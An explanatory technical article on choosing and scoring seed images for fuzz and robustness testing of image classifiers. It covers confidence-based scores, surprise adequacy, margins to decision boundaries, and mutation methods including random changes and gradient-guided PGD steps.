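# Choosing seed images for robustness tests of image classifiers

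## What is a seed image, and how are seeds usually chosen?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled pictures. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of a separate test set that it labels correctly. A robustness test measures whether the labels stay correct when the pictures change in ways that should not matter, such as a little noise or a dimmer light.

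A seed image is an existing picture that testers alter to test a classifier, and an altered copy of it is a mutant. Papers on attacks call the seed the source image. Testers mostly alter existing pictures because collecting and labelling new ones is slow and expensive. If the alteration is small enough, a mutant of an 8 is still an 8, so nobody has to label it again. Testers pick their seeds from a large set called the seed pool, which is usually the test set.

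### One handwritten 8

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Suppose the seed is an 8 from that set. The classifier returns ten class probabilities that add up to one, and its answer is the digit with the highest probability. For a clearly written 8, it might return 0.97 for 8 and 0.02 for 9. For a sloppier 8, with the lower loop squeezed almost shut, it might return 0.52 for 8 and 0.45 for 9. Both answers are correct, but the second is less certain. A common measure of certainty is the prediction confidence score (PCS), the highest probability minus the second highest, which is 0.95 for the clear 8 and 0.07 for the sloppy one.

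A classifier's decision boundary between 8 and 9 is the set of inputs where its answer switches from one digit to the other. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, plotted the region around this boundary for LeNet-4, a small network that classifies digits. The 8s and 9s formed two clusters. The network gave one digit a probability near 1 deep inside each cluster, and gave both digits about 0.5 in the strip between them. Testers are interested in this strip because many images from it still looked like plausible digits.

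An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference in content, yet the classifier changes its answer. The perturbation budget is the largest change to a seed that a test allows. In *DeepHunter*, a testing tool for neural networks, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) let a mutation change a small share of the pixels by any amount, or any number of pixels by a limited amount. Zhi, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the same rule in *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks*. For the 784-pixel image of the 8, their settings allow a mutation to change up to 15 pixels freely, or any number by less than 51 grey levels out of 255. Some testers drop pixel limits altogether. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) did so in *FuzzInsight* to include fog, rain and motion blur, which alter the whole picture and can exceed such limits.

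A failure is a mutant that the classifier labels differently from its seed's correct label. This is weaker evidence of a fault than a crash in ordinary software. As Duan and colleagues point out, a classifier will label any image of the right size, so if a mutation really turned the 8 into a 9, the test would count a failure even though the classifier was right. Testers use the budget in place of a person's judgement that the image still shows an 8.

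Researchers alter seeds in this way for both adversarial attacks and software testing. Duan and colleagues distinguish the two by their aims. Attacks are meant to succeed within an explicit limit on the change, while tests are meant to find many different kinds of faulty behaviour.

### The test loop

Fuzzing is the software tester's word for running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, carried the method over to neural networks, and DeepHunter followed within months. With small variations, a run goes like this:

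1. The tester picks a starting set of seeds from the pool, the 8 among them, and puts them in a queue.
2. The tool takes a seed from the queue.
3. It mutates the seed, perhaps by rotating the 8 a few degrees or adding noise, and throws away any mutant that exceeds the perturbation budget.
4. It runs the classifier on the remaining mutants.
5. If the classifier labels a mutant 9, the tool records a failure and sets that mutant aside.
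6. If the label is still 8 but the mutant set off new behaviour inside the network, the mutant joins the queue and can become the parent of further mutants. The tool discards the rest.
7. The tool returns to step 2 until the budget for the run is spent.

Xie and colleagues gave each run 24 hours, Zhi and colleagues 5,000 rounds, and Vekariya and colleagues 15,000 rounds. However long the run, every image in the queue descends from one of the starting seeds, so a style of handwriting that is missing at the start will probably stay missing. Some tools keep no queue of mutants. Duan and colleagues push each seed only once in each of many directions, so the starting set determines even more of the outcome.

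Step 6 depends on coverage. In ordinary software, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. That measure is useless for neural networks because, as Odena and Goodfellow explain, a network performs much the same matrix multiplications on every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten random inputs were enough to run 100% of the code of each of their 15 networks. They instead measured neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons (the network's individual computing units) whose output has passed a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of the neurons.

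Later criteria are finer. One divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into many sections and counts the sections that the tests have reached. Odena and Goodfellow store the pattern of activity that each input causes, and treat a mutant as new if its pattern is more than a set distance from every stored one. Under all of these criteria, if a slightly rotated 8 causes activity that no earlier image did, it goes back in the queue and the search continues from there.

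Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They explain the reasoning behind the method, which is that tests that exercise more of a network's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors. This is an assumption, and neuron coverage in particular supports it only weakly. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images bring neuron coverage close to 100%, whereas Pei and colleagues, using a threshold of 0.75 on three other digit networks, got only 58% to 84% from all 10,000 test images. Coverage figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the network.

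### Selection and scheduling

Seeds are chosen at two points in the loop. Seed selection (step 1) is the choice of a starting set before the run begins. Seed scheduling (step 2) is the repeated choice, during the run, of which seed to mutate next. A scheduler might favour seeds it has seldom used, or mutants recently added to the queue.

Papers use "selection" and "scheduling" inconsistently. Guo and colleagues separate the two, as here. Zhi and colleagues do too, but call scheduling "seed sampling". Vekariya and colleagues compare three "seed selection strategies", all of which are scheduling rules. They start from the whole test set, so choosing a starting set is hardly an issue in their experiments. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has a phase named "Seed Selection" that draws seeds afresh in every round, giving a higher probability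 to those that have added coverage or caused failures. Before comparing results across papers, readers should check whether each one chooses seeds once or in every round.

The main reason to select seeds, instead of starting from every available image, is that each seed gets more testing. With 5,000 rounds and 200 seeds, each seed and its descendants get 25 rounds on average. With all 10,000 MNIST test images as seeds, the average is half a round. Vekariya and colleagues argue for using the full set, because a random subset leaves out images that might have exposed different failures, and only a run on the full set shows what a tool could find. They concede that a longer queue is not enough by itself, since a scheduler can keep returning to the same few seeds.

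Zhi and colleagues state the selection problem formally:

C = argmax G(T(f, C, t)), over all subsets C of I

I is the seed pool, C a candidate starting set, f the classifier, T the testing tool and t the time budget. T(f, C, t) is the collection of test images that the tool produces from C. G measures the coverage those images reach, the number of failures among them, or the gain in robustness after retraining on them, and the tester wants it to be high. The experiments also fixed the size of C at 2%, 3% or 5% of the pool.

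Nobody can solve this problem directly, because there are more than 10^400 ways to choose 200 images from 10,000, and the only sure way to learn G for any one set is to run the test. Even that gives only an estimate, since mutation is partly random. Zhi and colleagues class the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no fast exact method is known, and use approximations, such as scoring every image beforehand and keeping those with the highest scores. The best set also depends on G, as they found that a starting set chosen for one goal did not do well on the others.

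### Random selection and the usual filter

Most researchers draw seeds uniformly at random from the pool. Pei and colleagues drew 2,000 per run. Xie and colleagues drew 1,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 500 for ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand classes. *DeepTest* (2017), which concerns car-steering networks rather than classifiers, reports an experiment that applied seven kinds of transformation, at ten settings each, to 100 seeds, producing 7,000 test images.

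Guo and colleagues confirm in their survey that most fuzzing studies choose seeds at random. Three of the exceptions sample within each class, so that every class has a seed. In 2026, Duan and colleagues still started from 100 randomly chosen seeds on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which left at least 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes without a seed.

Random selection takes no extra work, and the seeds resemble the pool, so the share of seeds that fail is a fair estimate of the share that would fail in the whole pool. Targeted selection gives up these advantages in the hope of finding more failures per hour.

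Before drawing seeds, though, testers normally remove the images that the classifier already gets wrong. Such an image is a known failure and, as Vekariya and colleagues say, needs no fuzzing to expose it. It would also inflate the failure count. If the classifier labels an unmodified 8 as a 3, it would probably label most of the mutants as 3 too, and the tool would log many failures that the mutations did not cause. Removing misclassified seeds also simplifies the choice of reference label. Duan and colleagues compare each mutant's label with the classifier's label for the seed, not with the true label, but for a correctly classified seed the two comparisons are the same.

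The filter removes more images when the classifier is less accurate. Vekariya and colleagues tested an MNIST network with 98.98% accuracy, for which the filter removes about 100 of the 10,000 test images. Their network for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of animals, vehicles and household objects, was 74% accurate, so the filter removes 2,600 of 10,000. Any failure rate measured after filtering applies only to images that the classifier originally classified correctly.

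Some studies need a different filter. Xie and colleagues compared three training stages of the same network, so they kept only seeds that all three labelled correctly, which meant no stage started at a disadvantage. Pei and colleagues used unlabelled seeds, so they could not check whether the networks classified them correctly. They instead required all the networks under test to give a seed the same label, then searched for mutants that the networks labelled differently. This check can accept a seed that every network gets wrong, such as an 8 that they all label 3.

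### Seeds in ordinary software testing

The word "seed" and the concern over how to choose seeds both come from fuzzing ordinary programs, where a seed is typically a file that the program can open. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues fuzzed the video program FFmpeg from an empty file, from existing videos and from randomly generated ones. The results varied with the seed, even between two valid files they made in different ways.

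Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues (2021) followed this up with more than 33 CPU-years of experiments in *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*. In one example, they ran the fuzzer AFLFast on a program that reads executable files. In ten hours it reached less than 1% of the program's code when it started from a meaningless string of characters, and about 38% when it started from one valid file. They also examined 28 fuzzing papers published since 2018, three of which did not mention how the seeds were chosen.

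The standard remedy in that field is corpus minimisation, which means keeping the smallest subset of files that still runs all the code the full collection runs. Herrera and colleagues took the 62,726 seeds that came with one network-security program, found that about half were exact duplicates, and cut the collection to 145. In their experiments, tests that started from minimised collections found bugs better than tests that started from an empty file, a single file or a large unpruned collection.

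Zhi and colleagues applied minimisation to classifiers, using neurons in place of code, but choosing seeds for a classifier differs from choosing them for a program. Many programs can be tested starting from an empty file, whereas a seed for the class 8 has to show an 8. Different networks can also do the same task, so seeds that suit one may not suit another. The largest difference is that a tester can estimate beforehand which images will change label soonest. It is difficult to tell how close a file is to crashing a program, which is why minimisation relies on coverage. A classifier, however, returns class probabilities for every image. After one pass over the pool, before making any mutants, the tester has reason to expect that the sloppy 8, with its top two probabilities at 0.52 and 0.45, will change label sooner than the clear one.

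## How can an image be scored as a seed before any test is run?

A seed score estimates how easily an image will lead to a failure. The tester ranks the pool by score and takes the starting set from one end. Most scores measure uncertainty, on the reasoning that a prediction is easier to change when the top class leads by a small margin. Guo and colleagues name PCS and surprise adequacy as two such measures for finding errors. Surprise adequacy compares a network's activity on an image with its activity on the training images. Other scores use the slope of the network's output, or a trial attack on a different network.

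### Scores from the class probabilities

The scores that take the least computation need only the class probabilities. In the table, p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ the second highest. The clear 8 (0.97, 0.02) and the sloppy 8 (0.52, 0.45) are the earlier examples. A (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and B (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) are invented predictions over three classes.

| Score | Formula | Uncertain when | Clear 8 | Sloppy 8 | A | B |
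|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | p₁ − p₂ | low | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| One minus top probability | 1 − p₁ | high | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of second to top | p₂ / p₁ | high | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Gini impurity | 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²) | high | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.545 | 0.625 |

All four scores rank the sloppy 8 above the clear one. With only two classes they would always agree, because p₁ determines p₂. With three or more they can disagree, as they do on A and B. PCS and the ratio rank A higher because its second most likely class is close in probability to the top class. Gini impurity ranks B higher because its remaining probability is spread more evenly. The score based on the top probability gives a tie because that probability is the same in both.

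Gini impurity comes from *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019), which used it to decide which of many unlabelled images people should label first. It is the chance that two labels differ if each is drawn independently according to the classifier's class probabilities. It is zero if one class has all the probability, and largest if every class has the same share, which for ten classes gives 0.9. Entropy, an older measure of uncertainty that uses logarithms, is largest at the same point, and *DeepGini* describes the two as almost equivalent. Feng, Wan and colleagues chose Gini impurity because it uses squares, which are simpler to compute.

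Neither A nor B is the correct choice in general. If the probabilities are accurate, the chance that the answer is wrong is 1 − p₁, which is 0.5 for both. Gini impurity measures something slightly different, and PCS measures the gap between the two highest probabilities. That gap seems more relevant for a tester who wants a mutation to change the label. Feng and colleagues were looking for images that the classifier already got wrong, whereas seed testers normally filter those out and look for correctly classified images whose predicted label will change under mutation.

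In practice, the scores are almost equally good at detecting existing errors. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared them on 16 combinations of network and dataset. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a more confident score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Top probability reached 0.876, the gap between the two highest raw class scores 0.874, and entropy 0.870.

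Computing any of these scores takes one forward pass (one ordinary run of the classifier) per image. It requires no labels or access to the network's internals, so the scores also work on a remote service that returns probabilities. Feng and colleagues ordered the 10,000 MNIST test images by Gini impurity in 0.45 seconds.

### Scores that need labels, training data or a second model

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a classifier it is usually −log p_y, where p_y is the probability given to the correct class y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes, and the size of that list, treated as a vector, is the score:

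‖∇ₓ(−log p_y)‖

Zhi and colleagues chose the seeds with the largest loss gradients. They wanted failures for retraining and expected a steep loss to make them easier to generate. Computing the score requires a backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients) in addition to the forward pass, as well as the correct label and access to the network's parameters.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how unfamiliar an image is to the network. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compute it as follows:

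1. Run every training image through the network and record the outputs of the neurons in one chosen layer. Each image's list of outputs is its activation trace.
2. Drop the neurons whose output hardly varies.
3. Take the new image, note its predicted class, and keep only the training traces with the same predicted class.
4. Place a small bell-shaped bump on each of those traces and average the bumps. The height of the result at the new image's trace is the estimated density, f̂(x).
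5. Compute LSA(x) = −log f̂(x).

A high LSA means that few training images of the predicted class caused similar activity in the classifier. Kim and colleagues compare within the predicted class because an image can look ordinary beside the whole training set but still be unusual for, say, the digit 8. Zhi and colleagues adopted LSA as a seed score because surprising inputs had proved harder to classify correctly, though in their tests seeds with low PCS led to more failures. Kim and colleagues wanted test images that are surprising, but not too surprising. A photograph of a traffic sign would get a high surprise score from an animal classifier, but it wouldn't be a useful test.

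LSA is slower to compute and less stable than a score based on probabilities. Feng and colleagues needed 9 seconds for an ordering based on LSA coverage and 1,177 seconds for one based on distances between activation traces, compared with 0.45 seconds for Gini impurity. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, point out that density estimation scales badly with the size of the training set, though they wrote an equivalent program that cut the running time of surprise adequacy by up to 97%. The result also depends on the layer used. In one task, spotting unusual inputs, AUROC was 0.99 with the best layer and 0.82 with another layer of the same network. Their MNIST experiments also showed that the score can change considerably when the same network is retrained from a new random start.

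A tester can also attack each image on a substitute, which is another model trained for the same task, and count the steps until the substitute's answer changes. This suits an attacker who can send images to the target but cannot compute its gradients. A common step-by-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget:

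x_k = clip(x_{k−1} + α · sign(∇L(x_{k−1})))

The score is the smallest k at which the substitute gives a wrong label, and seeds with a low k are tested first. Of the scores here, this one comes closest to measuring fragility, but it measures the substitute's rather than the target's. It therefore helps only if images near the substitute's decision boundary also tend to be near the target's.

Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so ten steps need at least ten times as much computation as PCS, not counting training the substitute. In *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), for example, ten PGD steps on 1,000 seeds took 0.3 seconds for MNIST, 3.7 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 228 seconds for a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

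### From low confidence to a short distance

The argument for low-confidence seeds rests on distance. A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. If z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, the conversion gives

p₂ / p₁ = e^(−(z₁ − z₂))

so ranking images by the ratio of their top two probabilities is exactly the same as ranking them by the logit gap, z₁ − z₂. PCS usually gives a similar order but not always the same one. An image with top probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 has a PCS of 0.20, and one with 0.30 and 0.12 has a PCS of 0.18, so PCS prefers the latter. The ratios are 0.6 and 0.4, so the ratio prefers the former. Such cases need many classes, because the second image has over half its probability outside the top two.

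At the decision boundary the top two logits tie, so the logit gap is zero. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of training methods for robustness, calls an image's distance to the nearest boundary point its margin. The logit gap is not itself a distance, though, since it is in units of the network's scores and a perturbation budget is in units of pixels. The slope of the gap connects the two:

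1. Let g(x) be the logit gap at the seed x. It is positive at the seed and zero at the boundary.
2. For a small change δ to the pixels, g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ, where ∇g(x) is the gradient of the gap.
3. For a change of a given length, the gap falls fastest if δ points directly against the gradient. It then falls by ‖∇g(x)‖ × ‖δ‖.
4. The gap reaches zero when that fall equals g(x), so the distance to the boundary is approximately g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖.

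Length here means Euclidean length. If the budget instead limits how much any single pixel may change, the same argument works with the sum of the absolute slopes in the denominator.

If two images have gradients of the same size, the one with the smaller gap is closer to the boundary, so low confidence should predict fragility. But gradient sizes differ between images, so a more confident image can be closer. Suppose one image has a gap of 2 and a gradient of size 5, which puts the boundary at a distance of about 0.4, and another has a gap of 6 and a gradient of size 60, which puts it at about 0.1. With two classes, their top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.998. Selecting by any confidence-based score would favor the first image, although the second is four times closer to a change of label.

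Scoring images by the size of the loss gradient also picks the wrong one, even though this score takes slope into account. For two classes and a correct answer, the size of the loss gradient equals (1 − p₁) × ‖∇g(x)‖, which is 0.12 × 5, or about 0.6, for the first image and 0.0025 × 60, or about 0.15, for the second. The second image has the steeper slope, but 1 − p₁ shrinks so quickly as confidence grows that its score is still lower. A tester who can compute gradients might do better to divide the gap by its slope, which takes one backward pass and no label.

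That estimate can be wrong because the slope at the seed may not hold all the way to the boundary. The nearest boundary may also belong to a class other than the runner-up, so a careful tester checks several classes. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) has a stricter version, in which the ratio of the logit gap to the local Lipschitz constant controls how large a change an image can withstand. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast the output can change anywhere near the image, so it also accounts for nearby points where the slope is steeper than at the seed. No efficient method for computing it exists, according to a proof cited by Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

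The formula also describes the worst direction, but the rotations and blurs a fuzzing tool applies to an image are not designed to move it toward the boundary. Kalita and Singh found that on CIFAR-10, compressing images as JPEGs changed the pixels about half as much as brightening them by 10%, yet compression changed 21.7% of the labels and brightening only 2.8%. Two seeds at equal distances from the boundary can therefore produce different numbers of failures, depending on which mutations the tool uses.

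### What a large logit gap rules out

Kalita and Singh also proved a rule that needs no approximation. If a mutation changes the label, the seed's logit gap was at most √2 times the length of the shift the mutation caused in the list of logits. This is because the winning logit and a rival must become equal, and the shortest shift that makes them equal moves each by half the gap. The logits must shift by at least 1.4 to close a gap of 2, and by at least 4.2 to close a gap of 6. The size of the pixel change needed to cause such a shift still depends on the slope.

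They turned the rule into a test that needs only an image's logit gap. They applied six mild changes to each of 1,000 unlabelled images: a rotation of two degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. For each image they recorded the largest logit shift, multiplied by √2. They then set a threshold that this value would exceed for only a chosen share of images, say 5%. A new image passes if its logit gap is above the threshold, and the chance that an image passes and one of the six changes alters its predicted label is at most 5%. The bound held in all 84 runs.

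Kalita and Singh meant this to give users of a classifier a guarantee that takes little computation. A tester could instead use it to leave out seeds that are unlikely to fail. That would be safe only for images like those in the calibration and mutations like the six it used. Stronger mutations would need a new threshold, which might be so high that hardly any image passed.

### When the logit gap tracks distance

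A tester can rank images by their distance to the boundary without knowing the exact distances, as long as images with smaller logit gaps are also closer to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if this holds for every pair of images. They proved that a cut-off on the logit gap can separate the fragile images from the rest, for any perturbation budget, if and only if the model is margin-consistent. In such a model, the 200 seeds with the smallest gaps are the 200 closest to the boundary.

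To see how close real models come, they studied 32 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all trained adversarially, meaning on attacked images with their correct labels. They estimated the true distance for each of the 10,000 test images by using an attack to search for the smallest change that altered the label. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of images, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none.

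Tau was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. At 0.74, a typical value for CIFAR-10, the logit gap puts about 87% of pairs in the right order. The other two networks had values of 0.28 and 0.43, or 64% and about 72% of pairs. Robustness did not predict which networks the gap would work poorly for, since the one at 0.43 was among the most robust in the study. Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to push images away from the boundary, which may weaken the link between gap and distance, though the experiments did not test this.

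The logit gap's weakness as a score seems to come from the early layers. A network's last layer is linear, so the distance to the boundary, measured in that layer's inputs, is exactly the logit gap divided by ‖w₁ − w₂‖, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights for the two classes. Using this distance instead of the plain gap barely changed tau, raising the worst case from 0.28 to 0.32. The gap's reliability depends on how the earlier layers stretch distances between images. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency appears when those layers stretch distances by roughly the same factor everywhere, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. In the example of the two gaps, the stretching was very uneven.

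For the two exceptions, they trained a small extra network that takes the last layer's inputs and predicts the distance, using measured distances for 5,000 training images. Tau rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for one and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other. The predicted distance could also serve as a seed score, but the tester must first attack thousands of images to train the network.

This evidence is limited for fuzzing mainly because every network in it had adversarial training, and most networks in fuzzing studies have not. Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinary networks because an attack can change the predicted label of practically any image with a tiny alteration, so differences in distance mean less. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to tissue images, makes the same point. The objection is weaker for rotation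 and random noise, which do not change an ordinary network's prediction for every image. A ranking could still be useful there, but tau values from robust networks do not show how good it would be.

### Miscalibrated confidence and confident errors

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 0.8. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, four networks with accuracies of 84% to 88% on CIFAR-10 had calibration errors of 0.008 to 0.017. The same four types of network had accuracies of 62% to 65% on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, and calibration errors of 0.115 to 0.135.

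Scores from a poorly calibrated network can still rank images well. If a network is overconfident because all its logits are too large by the same factor, dividing them by that factor corrects the probabilities and leaves the order of the logit gaps unchanged. The estimated distance also stays the same, because the gap and its gradient shrink by the same factor. Kalita and Singh found that this correction, called temperature scaling, left the average AUROC for error detection at 0.876. The correction matters more when a tester uses a fixed cut-off, such as every image with a PCS below 0.1, or compares scores between two networks.

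Uneven miscalibration is harder to deal with. Nearly half of the OCTMNIST training images show normal retinas, while the test set has equal numbers of its four classes. A network trained on such data tends to predict the common class, so some of its confidence reflects how common the class was in training rather than the scan itself. Correcting for the class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between the networks' accuracy and the stability of their answers. A list of low-confidence seeds from such a network may contain too many images of the rare classes.

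Classifiers get some images wrong with high confidence. Kalita and Singh found about 15 errors per 600 images among predictions with a top probability of at least 0.90. Mild changes to an image often leave such errors in place. On OCTMNIST, one network classified 63% of scans correctly, but its prediction stayed the same in 91% of the trials with altered copies. If the pool has labels, the usual filter catches these images. If it doesn't, a tester who samples only low-confidence images will miss them.

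Images that someone has already attacked can be misleading in a similar way. After PGD attacks that moved each pixel by at most 2 grey levels out of 255, top probability had an AUROC of 0.37 for telling clean images from attacked ones. This is below 0.5, which means the attacked images usually had the higher confidence. If a pool contains leftovers from earlier attacks, some very fragile images could therefore appear at the confident end of the list. Checking how far the answer and its confidence moved under the six mild changes gave an AUROC of 0.83. This check takes seven forward passes per image instead of one, and in practice made scoring 8 to 15 times slower.

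### Testers who want the most certain seeds

Some tests need the opposite kind of seed, an image that the model classifies confidently. DeepJudge, built by Chen and colleagues, tests whether one model is a copy of another. It scores each image by p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N², which is one minus the Gini impurity, and keeps the images with the highest scores. In the earlier example, it would take the clear 8 first and B last.

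DeepJudge then alters these seeds to fool the owner's model and tests the suspect model on the resulting images. A copy keeps much of the owner's decision boundary, so the images should fool it too, while an independently trained model should classify most of them correctly. On CIFAR-10, the average difference in accuracy between owner and suspect on these images was at most 0.32 for copies altered by further training or by removing some of their parameters, and about 0.92 for independently trained models.

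DeepJudge prefers high-confidence seeds because it needs failures that are peculiar to one model. Chen and colleagues reason that the owner's model has learned these images well, so they carry more of its unique features. An almost unreadable 8 would be a poor choice if independent models were also likely to misread it. DeepJudge can also use seeds that are hard to attack, because it has full access to the owner's model and can aim its attack directly at the decision boundary.

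The preference for high-confidence seeds did not hold when a thief adversarially trained the stolen CIFAR-10 model. The difference in accuracy rose to 0.94, so the copy looked independent on this part of the test, though the training also lowered its ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points. When Chen and colleagues switched to low-confidence seeds, they could again tell the copies from independent models. They suggest this may be because images already near the decision boundary can still cross it within the perturbation budget after adversarial training has smoothed it.

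Zhi and colleagues also compared low-scoring seeds with high-scoring ones. For both PCS and LSA, they built three kinds of starting set, one from the lowest scores, one from the highest and one from a spread. To build the spread, they divided the range of scores into equal intervals and took one image from each in turn until the set was full. This gives rare scores more weight than random selection does. If most images in a pool have a PCS near 1, random selection yields mostly confident seeds, whereas the spread includes about as many uncertain ones as the pool can supply.

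## How is a seed mutated into test images?

A seed leads to a failure only if some mutation moves it across a decision boundary, so its usefulness depends on the mutations the tool applies. Testers use random image changes, changes guided by the network's gradients, simulated weather and camera faults, and changes made inside a generative model. The two 8s from earlier can serve as seeds for all of these methods. The clear 8 has a logit gap of about 3.9, and the sloppy 8 has one of about 0.14.

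### Random image changes

In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues divide DeepHunter's eight built-in transformations into two groups. Contrast, brightness, blur and noise change pixel values. Translation, scaling, shearing and rotation are affine, meaning they move pixels but keep straight lines straight.

Brightening an image adds the same number to every pixel, and raising its contrast multiplies every pixel by the same number. Noise adds a different random number to each pixel, and blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. According to *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021), earlier tools draw the strength of each change from a uniform or normal distribution. The draw does not depend on where the decision boundary lies.

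DeepHunter then checks whether the mutant is still close enough to the seed. Let N be the number of pixels in the image, n the number that changed, and m the largest change to any of them in grey levels. The mutant passes if

n < 0.02 × N, or m < 0.2 × 255

For the 8, the limits are the 15 pixels and 51 grey levels given earlier. Adding 30 to every pixel passes because m is 30. Blackening a dozen white pixels passes because n is 12. Adding 60 to every pixel fails because it exceeds both limits. Each mutant is compared with the original seed, not with its parent, so brightening the 8 by 30 in one round and by another 30 in a later round also fails.

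Rotation needs separate treatment. Turning the 8 by a few degrees leaves it readable but changes pixels along every stroke, some from black to white, so the result would fail a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the upright 8. DeepHunter therefore applies at most one affine change, such as a rotation, to a seed and its descendants, but any number of pixel-value changes. Xie and colleagues set this limit because repeated affine changes tended to give invalid images. For example, six 30-degree rotations in a row would turn a 6 into a 9.

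Xie and colleagues reported that up to 98% of DeepHunter's mutants kept the meaning of their seed. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations* casts doubt on such rules, because a pixel limit is a poor guide to whether the content has changed and the outcome is sensitive to the threshold. The 2% limit also ignores which pixels change. Changing fifteen pixels may be enough to erase the left side of a thin 8, leaving something like a 3. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, enough to cover a small object completely.

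Other tools have looser checks. TensorFuzz caps the accumulated noise at a limit set by the user. DeepTest restricts the settings of each transformation and rejects mutants whose mean squared difference from the seed is too large, but *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* found that people could barely identify many of the images that passed. Some checks also miss images that are invalid because they have pixel values outside the range of 0 to 255.

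The right set of transformations also depends on the seeds. In *Robust Black-box Testing of Deep Neural Networks using Co-Domain Coverage*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2024) kept DeepHunter's limits and added random crops, changes of perspective and horizontal flips. They left out the flips for the two datasets of digits, presumably because mirroring a 2, unlike mirroring a truck, makes its label wrong.

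When the changes are random, the seed determines almost everything about the mutant, including the label, the object, its shape and its surroundings. The mutation can alter tone, sharpness, size and position, but brightening or rotating an image cannot, for example, turn a closed loop into an open one.

The tool can still steer random changes by selecting which mutants to keep. Gupta and colleagues built CoDoFuzz, which sorts mutants by predicted class and by the probability of that class. For a ten-class problem, it uses 100 probability bins per class, each holding up to ten images. The bins for confident predictions soon fill up, and the tool then keeps only mutants that fall into other bins. Many of these have less certain predictions, and the tool mutates them again, so the search moves towards low confidence without using gradients. On MNIST, the final test images had an average entropy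 of 0.92, compared with 0.54 or less under ten other coverage criteria. All the tests started from the same 1,000 correctly classified seed images, divided equally among the classes.

### Gradient-guided changes

If the tester has access to the network's parameters, the tool can compute which way to move each pixel to increase the loss. One step of PGD, the attack described earlier, moves every pixel by a fixed amount α, up if the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel is positive and down if it is negative. It then pulls back any pixel that has left the perturbation budget or the range of 0 to 255.

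Here are four invented pixels partway through an attack, with α set to 2 grey levels and a budget of 8 grey levels per pixel:

| Seed value | Value before the step | Slope of the loss | After moving | After pulling back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 124 | +0.004 | 126 | 126 |
| 120 | 128 | +0.001 | 130 | 128 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.010 | −2 | 0 |
| 90 | 88 | −0.00002 | 86 | 86 |

The second pixel was already at the edge of the budget and stays there. The third cannot get any darker. The fourth moves as far as the first, although its slope is 200 times smaller, because the step uses only the sign of the slope. Using only the sign helps with seeds that the classifier labels confidently. The loss is almost flat at the clear 8, so a step in proportion to the slope would hardly change the image, but the signs still point towards the boundary.

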